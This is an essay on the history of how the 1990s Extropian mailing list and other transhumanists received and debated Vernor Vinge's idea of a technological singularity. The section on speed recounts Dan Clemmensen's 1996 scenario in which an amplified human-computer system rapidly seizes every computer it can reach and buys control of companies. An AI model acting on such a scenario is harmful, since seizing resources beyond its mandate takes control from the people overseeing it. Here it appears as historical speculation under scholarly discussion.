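# How the Extropians and other transhumanists of the 1990s received Vernor Vinge's singularity

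## How Vinge's idea reached the Extropians and spread

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the term "technological singularity" for the creation of minds greater than human and the break in human affairs that he expected to follow. In the 1990s, some of the idea's keenest readers were transhumanists, people who hold that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. The Extropians, a mostly American group of transhumanists with a magazine, an institute and an email list, argued about it for years. Some on the list wanted to spread the idea to the whole world, while others thought it could become a cult.

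### Vinge's essay

In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he called his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Writing partly as a novelist, he worried that if people soon built intelligences greater than their own, nobody could write a believable story set more than a century ahead, unless a nuclear war held back progress in between.

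Vinge gave the full statement of his idea in March 1993, in a talk for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

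Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Computers might "wake up" with it. A large network might do so together with its users. The link between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, or IA. He thought it was very likely easier to achieve than pure AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in the human brain.

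The rest of the argument depends on a loop in which greater minds make faster progress, including in creating still greater minds on a still shorter time scale. The mathematician I. J. Good had described this loop in the 1960s as an "intelligence explosion". Vinge compared it to evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, which tests changes in the world itself, while humans can simulate possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would be as far from humans as humans are from the lower animals. Vinge wrote in his abstract that shortly after such minds arrive, "the human era will be ended."

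Vinge's dates were less well supported than the loop. He based them on the steady growth of computer hardware, on which three of his four routes depend, and he granted that software would probably lag behind, with many false starts. He also reported that participants at a 1992 workshop at the computer maker Thinking Machines could not agree on how much hardware would match a brain. A majority accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away. One minority thought the largest machines of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If the last group was right, Vinge wrote, the singularity might never come, and hardware growth would level off early in the twenty-first century because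 nobody could automate the design work that further growth required.

### The Extropians and their magazine

Max More, the Extropians' founder, grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and took the name More as a reminder to keep improving himself. He went to the University of Southern California as a graduate student. According to James Hughes's *The Politics of Transhumanism*, he met another graduate student there, T. O. (Tom) Morrow, and the two founded a magazine, *Extropy*. *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement, says the first issue came out in the late summer of 1988 in fifty copies. According to the Extropy Institute, a few years later it was a glossy journal on sale in major bookstores.

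The word "extropy" was coined as the opposite of entropy. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. The movement was libertarian, and one of its principles, "Spontaneous Order", was that free markets create order and states destroy it. Its email list started in 1991. More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and it held its first conference in Sunnyvale, California, in 1994, with Moravec as keynote speaker. Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, credits much of the group's later visibility to the journalist Ed Regis, who attended and then wrote about the Extropians for *Wired*. By March 1995 they had been on the cover of a British Sunday paper, The Observer (1995), which introduced More as a pony-tailed thirty-year-old whose followers wanted people to stop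 feeling bad about the future.

Two other members, Anders Sandberg and Robin Hanson, are important to how the singularity was received. Sandberg, a young Swede trained in computational neuroscience, kept a web glossary of transhumanist terms. When a would-be screenwriter asked the list for a glossary of the singularity in July 1997, Sandberg answered. Hanson had spent nine years working on artificial intelligence, statistics and hypertext publishing at Lockheed and NASA, according to a moderator who introduced him at a later talk. He then turned to social science. By 1996 he was posting from Caltech, and by 1998 he held a health-policy fellowship at Berkeley.

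There is little evidence that *Extropy* magazine brought Vinge's idea to the Extropians. Reboil's *Extropy* page lists the contents of issues 2 to 17, in which the word "singularity" appears in two titles and Vinge is never listed as an author. A 47-page issue from 1993, indexed in Neural's *Extropy n.2* entry, opened with Moravec's "Pigs in Cyberspace" and went on to electronic cash, nanocomputers and self-transformation. Titles are a crude measure, since an article can discuss an idea without naming it in the title.

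The two titles add little to this account. One belongs to an interview in issue 13, "Souls, Cyberspace, Sins, & Singularity". The other, "A Post-Singularity Phase Change", is the subtitle of *Traversable Wormholes* (Price, 1993), an article in issue 11 about travel between the stars. Michael Price used the singularity as background. He expected AI, uploading (the copying of a human mind from a brain into a computer) and full nanotechnology, meaning Eric Drexler's proposed machines that build things atom by atom, all to arrive before practical interstellar travel. Uploaded minds would run about a million times faster than brains, so a trip to the nearest star would feel to them like millions of years, and a culture could hold together only across a couple of light-minutes. Price concluded that they would need wormholes. He offered no case for the singularity, which suggests that he expected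 readers to know the idea already.

The Extropians may have picked up Vinge's idea from the lists of new words in their magazine, *Extropy*. More (2001) republished a collection of such words, most of them from the magazine. It defines "singularity" as a point or short period when "our self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously", so that nobody can reliably conceive of anything beyond it. More credited Vinge and gave the year 1986, when Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* was published. The collection dates from about 1992 and was last substantially updated in 1994, with only a quick edit in 2001, so the definition is probably an early one, though More did not say which entries had appeared in print.

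The magazine did print one substantial piece about a sudden break in history, Hanson's (1994) *If Uploads Come First*, which used a different argument. Hanson asked what would happen if artificial intelligence turned out to be among the hardest design problems people ever face. Computers would then match the brain in raw power well before anyone could program them to think. If scientists meanwhile learned to model small units of the brain, such as synapses and cells, and the connections between them, they could copy a whole brain into a computer without understanding how it thinks. Programmers can similarly move software to a new machine without knowing why it works.

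Most of the consequences come from copying. Hanson imagined a contract lawyer who is an upload and agrees to be copied repeatedly, as long as each copy can expect to earn enough to find life worth living after paying off a loan for its own hardware. A few uploads who reason this way are enough to push the wages of contract lawyers down to nearly the lowest that any one of them would accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers could be copies of the same person. Since uploads need no childhood or schooling, their numbers could grow as fast as factories can make bodies and brains, and Darwinian selection would again begin to shape human values. Hanson also calculated that a fast upload could have a body seven millimetres tall that moved about 260 times faster than a person and was hot enough to glow in air.

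Total wealth would rise in this world while wages fell, so Hanson advised people to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, rather than try to stop them. Like Vinge, he expected an abrupt change, which he called a "sharp transition", but they disagreed about what would cause it. The minds in Hanson's scenario are human. Vinge called a human-level mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity", and he thought the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about the stronger kind.

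### The form letter

People argued about the singularity at length on the email list. In late November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen, proposed that members jointly write an "Extropian Form Letter", an article or pamphlet to introduce newcomers to the idea. He thought the singularity would spread faster than Extropian culture because it was smaller, easier to remember, and enough by itself to start a person looking into the future. His proposed title was "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". He expected the end of history to catch the eye, the date to convey urgency, and the last clause to keep readers from grouping the letter with religious prophecies and tired doomsday warnings. His fifteen-point outline began with the doubling of computer power, went on to runaway intelligence amplification and nanotechnology's replacement of the economy, and included "Interim Meaning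 of Life" near the end.

Hal Finney (1996), who had written on electronic cash for *Extropy*, answered the same evening, almost point by point. He liked the outline as a big picture but doubted nearly all of its dated predictions. He wrote that people had predicted breakthroughs in AI since the 1950s, but progress had been almost non-existent. Uploading needed breakthroughs in a very large number of fields, and the experiments might put conscious minds through something horrible. Nanotechnology needed an assembler (a machine that places atoms), which is very hard to build without already having one. He also pointed out that engineers already used fast computers to design faster ones, so the feedback loop in Yudkowsky's outline was under way and had so far produced ordinary exponential growth. On the meaning of life, he argued that nobody can promise that what comes after the singularity will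 be meaningful if nobody can understand it.

Yudkowsky held to the plan. He replied that the letter should avoid the word "Extropian" wherever possible, because "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon", and that the sole goal was to reach a majority of the human race as soon as possible. Damien Sullivan, who posted under a name adapted from one of Vinge's novels, was unimpressed. Writing as Twirlip of Greymist (1996), he said that some members might find the strong version of the singularity more cultish than Extropianism in general. He asked how Bangladeshi and African peasants would respond to the package. He also suggested that "singularity" might be a poetic term, no more exact than "sunrise".

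This exchange was fairly typical of how the idea spread on the list. An enthusiast proposed a plan for mass conversion, and friends criticized it in detail within hours. They were less precise about the idea's history. Finney thought that Vinge had invented the term in *Marooned in Realtime*. Yudkowsky, who had first encountered it in a postscript to one of Vinge's stories, corrected him, but neither mentioned the 1983 *Omni* piece.

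### *The Spike*

On 1 December another member, Damien Broderick (1996), an Australian writer of science fiction and popular science, told the thread that he was halfway through a book on the singularity. He would call it *The Spike*, a name shorter than Vinge's and, he thought, easier for people without a background in physics or mathematics. He and his publisher hoped for a huge audience.

The book appeared in Australia in 1997, and Broderick revised it for a 2001 edition. According to Dan Clemmensen (1997), its core came from the list, whose members had spent much of the previous year debating whether the change would be an abrupt "spike", begun by a small group, or a broader and slower "swell". He said that Broderick made the debate far more coherent, added a lot of material on Moravec and Drexler, and included nearly everyone who had taken part in the index. Clemmensen was not a neutral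 witness, since the book quoted him at length, but Yudkowsky independently described finding about six pages on his own ideas and a footnote of blunt comments on the list. Clemmensen, who called himself the most radical of the group, had wrongly predicted in May 1996 that the singularity would occur within a decade.

Broderick himself expected a longer wait. On the book's second page he placed the upheaval around 2050, "or maybe even 2030". A single technology usually follows an S-curve: it improves slowly, then steeply, then flattens as it nears its limits. But a new technology often begins its own climb as the old one flattens, and Broderick argued that the successive curves add up to a line that keeps getting steeper. This assumes that a successor always appears. None does in Vinge's own scenario for a world without a singularity, where hardware levels off because nobody can automate its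 design.

In a later essay, *Tearing Toward the Spike* (2001), Broderick listed possible futures; the details here come only from that essay. Some of his paths to the Spike were Vinge's: machines that reach the human level and then improve themselves, direct augmentation of people, groups that think together over the internet, and biotechnology. The others were uploading and nanotechnology, both favourites on the Extropians' mailing list. He also described several futures with no Spike, in which a catastrophe ends progress, life goes on much as before, or AI reaches the human level and stalls there.

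Yudkowsky wrote an affectionate review of the book for the list in August 1997. In *Review of "The Spike"*, Yudkowsky (1997) called it a fine book and added "Wrong, of course", which he thought was the best anyone can hope for when writing about the future. He especially liked its distinction between Transcension, Inflexion Point and Event Horizon, three senses of "singularity" close to the three kinds that Sandberg distinguished.

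Yudkowsky's complaints were partly personal. Broderick had reacted with horror to his suggestion of tinkering with children's brains, and had quoted his dramatic conclusions without the technical paragraphs behind them, which made him come across as "a little socialist". Yudkowsky also disliked the moments when Broderick, a longtime list member, pretended to be shocked by ideas he heard every day. His more substantial objection was to the premise. Broderick kept trying to picture life after the singularity in human terms, which Yudkowsky thought was a waste of time. He believed that people could not work it out, and that in any case they should leave it to their future selves and concentrate on getting there.

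Outside the list, the huge audience was slow to appear. In *THE SPIKE reviewed*, Broderick (1997) reported in November that he had done many "terrific radio interviews" but had seen surprisingly few newspaper and magazine reviews. Two were venomous, one of them by a former chairman of Australia's Commission for the Future. A favourable review by a former politician had at last appeared in the Melbourne *Age*.

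In June 2001 the science fiction novelist Norman Spinrad reviewed the revised edition more harshly in *Asimov's*. Broderick (2001) shared the opening of the review with the list in *Norman Spinrad on THE SPIKE*. Spinrad found the book "occasionally fascinating, sometimes boring and generally disturbing", and complained that Broderick seemed to forget that such speculation is a kind of science fiction. He also wrote that Vinge appeared to have become "the central prophet of a little cult", though he wrongly credited Vinge with coining "the Spike". Sullivan had accused the Extropians of cultishness directly more than four years earlier.

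### Hanson's symposium

By 1998 the list had produced thousands of messages on the singularity but, in Hanson's opinion, little real criticism. Hanson (1998) explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that the conversations rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. To fix this, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings, in at most 1,500 words each, and asked Vinge to reply. In August, Hanson (1998) told the list in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* that Vinge, the commentators and anyone else interested would then debate the matter there for two weeks. Excerpts would go into *Extropy Online*, the magazine's web successor.

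Hanson sought comments from well beyond the movement. He invited Good, Moravec and Drexler, all of whom Vinge had discussed in 1993, and Gunther Stent, who had predicted an end to progress, a forecast Vinge had contrasted with his own. He also invited the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, along with regulars such as Finney, Clemmensen, Sullivan, Broderick and Yudkowsky. Thirteen of the 34 people invited sent comments. Vinge answered them, and the open discussion ran from 6 to 20 September 1998. On its second day, Finney and Hanson (1998) disagreed over what a claim about the speed of progress measures.

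More and Vita-More later published part of the exchange as a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), with contributions from Hanson, More, Sandberg, Broderick, the novelist David Brin, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Michael Nielsen and Alexander Chislenko, who posted regularly to the list. Hanson did not claim that the experiment had worked, and left readers to judge how critical the discussion had been.

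## What "singularity" meant, and whether anyone could see past it

By the time Hanson held his symposium in 1998, transhumanists were using the word "singularity" in several senses. Sandberg wrote on his web page that there was "no clear definition". He thought most people meant a future time when society, science and the economy change too fast for anyone today to imagine the result, and when humanity becomes posthumanity. The Extropians' FAQ defined it as the time when technology develops fastest. Sandberg also repeated a joke from a transhumanist glossary that the singularity is a black hole in the Extropian worldview.

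### Rival definitions

Sandberg sorted the meanings into three kinds, and Broderick repeated them in his comment for the symposium:

- Transcension: people become more than human, by augmentation or uploading, and change into something completely different and unknowable.
- Inflexion Point: progress has been climbing the steepening half of an S-shaped curve, and now passes the middle and begins to slow.
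- Wall, or Prediction Horizon: a date comes after which people cannot predict or understand much of what is going on, because the world has become too weird.

The Inflexion Point differs from the other meanings and matches the definition in the Extropians' list of questions. On the simplest S-curve, the logistic, progress X grows at the rate rX(K − X), where K is the ceiling and r is a constant, and this rate is highest when X reaches K/2. A singularity in this sense would come when half of all progress was still ahead and the pace was about to fall, and it would not require a superhuman mind. Broderick added that a Wall may look like a Transcension only because people don't know what is behind it. A Wall does not imply that anyone will re-engineer space-time or rewrite the laws of physics.

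Bostrom divided the idea into three claims: Verticality (the speed of technological development "becomes extremely great"), Superintelligence (somebody creates superhuman artificial intelligence) and Unpredictability (beyond some point, people can predict nothing, except maybe what they can deduce directly from physics). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If Verticality and Superintelligence turned out to be true and Unpredictability false, he asked, would there have been no singularity, or one whose nature Vinge had got wrong? He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people would not misunderstand each other.

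Whether there was a singularity depends on the definition. If the singularity is a Wall, there was none. There was also none by the definition of Clemmensen, who used the word for the point past which prediction becomes meaningless and believed he was following Vinge. The answer is less clear for Sandberg's Transcension, because people would have become very different but not unknowable. The Inflexion Point definition can't be applied, because none of Bostrom's claims is about when progress slows down.

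Bostrom answered that there would have been a singularity. In September 1997, a year before the symposium, Bostrom had told Clemmensen that his definition made the singularity relative to an observer at a particular moment. If Bostrom found a way to predict something meaningful about the future of intelligence, no singularity would occur for him, even while computing power exploded around him. He wanted to keep the word "singularity" for the explosion and call Clemmensen's concept "the horizon".

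If a singularity is unpredictable by definition, people can sensibly argue only about whether one will happen. If unpredictability is a separate claim, they can dispute it and still accept much of the rest of Vinge's picture, as Bostrom did.

Alexander Chislenko liked the feature that Bostrom disliked. He no longer expected a single point at which development would speed up without limit or break, and he proposed the name "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer, many points of entry and a position that nobody quite reaches. He wrote that the singularity had already arrived for most people, since they had never tried to understand how technology and society were changing. In the open discussion, Michael Lorrey, another list member, took this further. He argued that people who amplify their own intelligence also see further ahead, so the horizon moves back as they approach it and the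 singularity is always in the future.

Peter McCluskey, another of the symposium's commentators, objected to the name because of its mathematical meaning. He thought the idea was useful for jolting ordinary people out of expecting linear change and into expecting an S-curve. But a mathematical singularity is often a point where some quantity becomes infinite, and he thought this encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect a "square wave", a jump from one level straight to another. He suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension" instead, though Transcension was already the name of the version that worried Sandberg most.

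Vinge agreed with McCluskey that the greatest weakness of "singularity" was probably that it suggested infinity, which he said he had never meant. He liked the term "the transcendence", apart from its religious associations. He had been attracted to "singularity" by its use in general relativity and mathematical modelling for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed.

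Vinge was less willing to accept "horizon". On 19 September he granted that a person who became greater than human would see the change as a horizon, but he gave two reasons for keeping "singularity". First, "horizon" sounded to him like the technological horizons of the past, which ordinary human minds were flexible enough to cope with, and he expected a change more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Second, "horizon" implies a traveller who remains the same individual on the way. Vinge compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, since it includes everything the embryo was, but few people would say the embryo had moved along to better things. He also imagined the fluid, short-lived processes of distributed computer systems having human-level minds, and could not see how the usual notion of a persistent self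 would survive that.

This reply answers Lorrey better than it answers Bostrom. It gives a reason to think that nobody will pass through the singularity as a continuous observer, but Bostrom asked what people on this side of it can predict.

On 18 September, Yudkowsky posted an explanation for the disagreement in the style of the King James Bible, ending with "And they are still debating". He wrote that each man saw the singularity according to his profession. The mathematician Vinge saw self-reference and the breakdown of models, the economist Hanson saw a revolution that would go at a rapid but knowable pace, and Yudkowsky, who listed himself as a cognitive engineer, saw intelligence tearing down the foundations of the world.

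In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky separated three schools of thought about the singularity, much as Bostrom had. He wrote that their core claims support each other but their strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, if forecasters can extend a smooth curve of progress to any date, then they can see past the singularity. By 2010 Sandberg's list of meanings had grown from three to nine.

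### The goldfish argument

Of Bostrom's three claims, Unpredictability drew the most fire. Vinge had written in 1993 of "an opaque wall across the future", and elsewhere that things beyond it are "completely unknowable". He supported this with a comparison, which can be set out as an argument:

1. Posthumans will stand to humans as humans stand to goldfish.
2. Goldfish cannot understand humans.
3. So humans cannot understand posthumans.

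Vinge supported the comparison with a list of things posthumans might do. They could communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, copy and merge pieces of their egos, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem. These abilities are strange, but the fact that Vinge could describe them weakens the argument a little.

Hanson attacked the comparison for assuming that minds stand on a single ladder of intelligence and that no creature can understand another well above it. He argued that theories of language, logic and computation draw a sharp line between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and restricted systems, which cannot. Humans crossed that line when they acquired language. Goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, so the size of the gap hardly matters. Humans can think abstractly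 and have sciences of mind to help them. Hanson accepted that understanding the most competitive new minds might require concepts nobody had yet developed, but he saw little reason to think people could not develop them or have them explained. He pointed to quantum computers, about which researchers had learned a great deal in a few years of serious work.

One step in Hanson's argument is weak. As further evidence, he said that even some really stupid computer intelligences could understand almost anything if people explained it in enough detail. That is a very limited kind of understanding. A computer in 1998 could have followed complete instructions for calculating income tax, but few people would have said it understood taxation. If humans will understand posthumans only in that way, Vinge has conceded very little.

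Damien Sullivan reached a similar conclusion from the theory of computation, in an essay he first wrote for the list in reply to Yudkowsky. Given enough time and memory, a universal Turing machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can, and people seem able to act as such machines. Other minds may be faster or hold more at once, but Sullivan compared these differences to those between a Pentium and an 8086, an earlier chip in the same family. A difference in kind would be like that between any computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no evidence of such a level above the human one.

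He also imagined a newborn superintelligence to which everything humans had ever learned was as obvious as small numbers are to people. It could quickly explore further, but a broad-minded human with enough time could perhaps still follow. In July 1998 Sullivan objected that people who expect AI rely on the Church–Turing thesis (roughly, that a Turing machine can do anything that counts as computing) and then assume that the AI will do something beyond a Turing machine.

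The argument depends on "enough time and memory". Michael Nielsen gave a good example of why this matters, though he was arguing for something else. Computer scientists have proved that a problem called Succinct Circuit Value has no efficient solution on an ordinary computer or a quantum one. A machine could solve it given enough time, but even modest cases are out of reach in practice. Likewise, a human might be able to understand a posthuman's plans in principle but not in practice. Sullivan partly agreed, allowing that some ideas could be too big for a human memory and that minds thinking a thousand times faster might one day "swamp us all", though he did not think this inevitable. Hanson's partial answer was that groups already understand things that no single member does, so humanity can understand more than one person's memory allows.

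In a July 1998 post that he sent to the list again for the symposium, Finney did not dispute the comparison but asked whether lower animals really do so badly. An insect probably understands nothing in the human sense, so its failure to understand people proves little. But evolution has built a model of the world into its behaviour, and Finney asked whether that model works as well on humans as on other things. To a fair extent it does. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is a successful prediction, since some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have lived off humans for a very long time. Finney concluded that people might be like ants compared with the minds that come after the singularity and still correctly predict some simple things about them.

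This reply is clever, but people can't acquire a model of posthumans the way insects acquired their models of humans. Natural selection shaped insects over many generations as those with bad models died, whereas nobody has lived beside a posthuman yet. An insect's model also tends to fail when humans do something new, such as spraying insecticide, and Vinge expected new behaviour from posthumans.

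Nielsen and Bostrom disputed the conclusion that the posthuman world would be unknowable. Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and pointed out that a prediction need not be certain. Nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 presidential election, but people could reasonably give it a very high probability. Predicting something about the posthuman world only requires reasons to think some futures are more likely than others.

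Physics already rules out some abilities for any mind, however intelligent. Special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no mind will ever do it. In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. They used only facts known since the 1920s, so even people with a complete theory of physics would still have a lot to discover about what it permits.

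Nielsen admitted that limits like these were perhaps not very interesting, and he was not sure that anyone could say much about the social, political and economic institutions of such a world. Bostrom's definition of Unpredictability already makes an exception for what people can deduce from physics, so Nielsen's best examples do not refute that version of the claim. But they do count against a different belief, common among enthusiasts, that everything physics allows will soon become possible and that there is therefore no point in thinking about it. Vinge recalled once suggesting, possibly through a character in a story, that after the singularity people could attain any goal they could state and measure. He conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain.

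Bostrom offered predictions that went beyond physics. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were many competing agents, economics should predict some of their behavior. He also thought people could infer a good deal from the values a superintelligence's makers gave it. He distinguished these predictions from knowing what posthuman life would feel like. A human might correctly predict that posthumans would fill the universe with pleasure and still have no idea what that pleasure was like. Bostrom was willing to call posthumans incomprehensible in that sense, which may be the most defensible part of the goldfish comparison.

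Yudkowsky defended the idea that no one could see past the singularity. He argued that people who imagine life after it make unexamined assumptions that ultimately rest on evolution, human-scale physics or the game theory of mortal creatures, and that none of these three would survive. He asked whether superintelligent agents would have conflicting goals or limited resources, or whether there would even be more than one. His test for any claim about the world afterwards was whether its author could program the argument into an AI that began with no assumptions. Yudkowsky's argument does weaken Bostrom's prediction from economics, which requires several competing agents, and Bostrom himself suspected that there might be only one. But Yudkowsky gave much less support for his claim that none of the old principles would survive than for his warning that some might not. He also made predictions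 of his own fairly freely, including that Earth and the Sun would be reshaped into computing elements.

### Whether "unknowable" closed the subject

Several people thought the claim did harm whether or not it was true. Sandberg called the Transcension the most dangerous of his three kinds because it was the most overwhelming. He complained that many discussions ended with someone saying that nobody could predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as a believer might end an argument by appealing to God's will. He thought the idea also left people feeling helpless before something inevitable. According to Bostrom, Drexler had warned against the same version of the concept in an after-dinner speech at Extro3, an Extropian conference. Bostrom described that version as an excuse for people to close their minds.

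Hanson complained directly to Vinge that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for a great many smart people. He wrote that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for trying to analyse what would happen after the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. He added that Vinge could not really believe that this future was unknowable, since Vinge admitted that he liked to think about what it would be like.

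That July, Hanson had already argued on the list with someone who wanted to see predictions derived from first principles. He offered one of his own papers as an example, but he mainly argued that most human knowledge does not take the form of equations. He also said that even people who know nothing about a subject can often learn something by working on it, so current ignorance is a poor reason to reject inquiry.

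Bostrom's version of the complaint was that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, then nobody can know how present choices would affect it, and there is no reason to try to make it go well. Few people on the list were ready to accept that conclusion. The complaint shows how much a person gives up by fully believing that this future is unknowable, but it does not show that the belief is false.

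### Vinge's replies

Vinge was surprised by what people criticized. In earlier conversations they had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one, but now the most common objection was to unknowability. He told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against the view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way, perhaps slowly. His intuition was against this view, and he still supported the strong claim for that reason. He also offered a milder claim that he thought was still very credible, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in quality from past progress and less knowable.

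Vinge had been moving toward Hanson's view for some years. He wrote that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and a superhuman might resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, whose conscious part made decisions based on a vast amount of unconscious work. He borrowed this picture from Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*, in which a mind consists of many simpler agents. Such a creature is fairly easy to imagine, as Vinge himself said.

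On 13 September Sullivan told the list that nobody fully understands a Boeing 747, and that the head of a large company bases decisions on more prior processing than any one person could do, so the organisation is not human even though the consciousness at the top is. By this standard, he argued, language, money, writing and law had already brought about the singularity, or people were living in it. He granted that if human beings dissolved into an "inhuman soup of thinking abilities", a novelist would be unable to write about it, and that this would count as a singularity of a basic kind. An economist might meanwhile record only a modest rise in national product. That would be Unpredictability without Verticality, the reverse of Bostrom's test.

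Vinge replied without rebuking his fans. He said that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans despite his intuition, and that if the change was gradual, it was "a matter of life and death" that people do so.

Hanson was largely satisfied. On 7 September, the second day of the open discussion, he wrote that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though "for some reason" Vinge still liked the word. Hanson found "qualitatively less understandable" hard to object to. He now wanted to discuss how fast the change would be, since he thought this was the radical part of Vinge's claim.

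Hanson had difficulty keeping people on the subject. By 11 September he was complaining that he had asked about Vinge's concept in particular, to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". If Vinge would not defend it, Hanson would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong thing to ask. "I'm asking about *Earth's* Singularity", he wrote. He saw the singularity as a real event that happens to civilizations, and Vinge as the person who had noticed it. Vinge's idea of it mattered no more than anyone else's, except where it described the event correctly.

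Yudkowsky was right that an event does not depend on anyone's description of it, but nobody had yet observed the singularity, so people could not check their descriptions against it. Hanson's method at least gave people a fixed text to criticise, as long as the text's author would stand by it.

On 16 September, Hanson forwarded a statement to the list in which Vinge repeated two points from his written replies. Vinge wrote that creating superhuman intelligence seems plausible if technical progress continues "for another few years", and that its existence would lead to kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. Beyond that, he wrote, the form of the posthuman environment was "not at all specified or restricted". He liked to speculate about it, often in conflicting scenarios, and regarded them as relevant as long as they grew out of the two points.

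The statement no longer included the wall or the goldfish. Almost any of the commentators could have agreed with it, because its first point has no definite date and Hanson had already accepted the second nine days earlier. It would also pass Bostrom's test, because progress can be less understandable than before and still be partly predictable.

Hanson answered within the hour, "O.K. Uncle." He conceded that he had been wrong to think Vinge's concept was specific enough to keep a discussion focused. By "singularity", he wrote, Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson added that Vinge's dramatic opinions about when this would happen and how fast things would change afterwards were not part of the concept, and that Vinge was not willing to elaborate on or defend them.

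## How fast the change would be

On the second day of the open discussion, Hanson wrote that Vinge's picture was radical because it claimed superhuman AI would arrive within a few decades and transform the world within a few years after that. Hanson thought most people could accept the rest of the picture if it had a billion years to come true. By the time of the discussion, Dan Clemmensen had been arguing for a timetable of hours and weeks for more than two years.

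### Spike or swell

Clemmensen described his scenario in *Paths to the Singularity*, a paper of April 1996. He later lost the paper, and Broderick reposted it in 2002. The scenario begins with a partnership between a computer system and one or more people. The people set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, while the computer stores, retrieves, calculates and turns data into moving pictures. Clemmensen liked this route because it needs no breakthrough in AI or neuroscience. He thought that a screen, a joystick and a microphone would probably be enough hardware, and that the software was the hard part.

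In Clemmensen's scenario, once the partnership is modestly more intelligent than the most intelligent human, it starts rewriting its own software. Within a few hours at most, it is making the best possible use of every computer it can reach, probably the whole internet. It then buys control of suitable companies and orders new machine tools and more computers. Clemmensen estimated that a human-level mind would need between a few days and three weeks for this stage, and that the partnership might need only hours. He declined to predict what came next. The industrial stage looks the most optimistic, since factories would have to design, build and deliver new kinds of machinery within weeks at most, and perhaps within hours.

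In May 1998 Clemmensen and Sandberg compared their expectations on the list. Clemmensen called his own the "spike" and Sandberg's the "swell", and described each on three axes:

| | Spike | Swell |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | One person, or at most a few | Much of the research community, perhaps all of society |
| How long it takes | Days or weeks | Perhaps a decade |
| Superintelligences afterwards | One, perhaps with people inside it | Probably many |

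They also agreed on the point in dispute. In the spike, someone finds a way to amplify intelligence, and the amplified mind is clever enough to quickly find another, then another. In the swell, a better interface helps its users a little, but the next problem still takes a lab full of specialists to solve. Sandberg added that the spike requires a boost to general intelligence, while he expected most methods to boost particular skills. An amplified programmer facing a hardware problem could learn nanotechnology from scratch, but it might be quicker to give the amplifier to people who already know the field.

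Clemmensen admitted that history supported Sandberg. Movable type, the computer and the graphical interface had all amplified intelligence, and none had set off a spike. He answered that a spike can happen only once, so history is no guide. That is a reason not to rule out a spike, but it is no reason to expect one.

Broderick was uneasy about what had happened to his word "spike". Broderick (1998), in *Spike or Swell*, explained that he had meant it as a memorable synonym for Vinge's singularity, and that he did not himself expect the break to come overnight or even within a year. Clemmensen apologised and went back to an older term, "phase change", but the confusion lasted. When More said in 2001 that he expected "a powerful swell, rather than a sudden spike", Broderick (2001), in *That swell spike*, replied that the difference depends on the scale of the graph, because a change that feels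 like a swell to the people living through it will look like a spike on any chart that covers much more than a century.

### Doublings that speed themselves up

Vinge expected rapid change because he thought minds that simulate possibilities faster also make progress faster. Hanson read this as a claim that progress speeds up when the processors behind it get faster, and he saw two problems. Growth had sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, though brains ran no faster. Then computers became vastly faster, and growth hardly changed.

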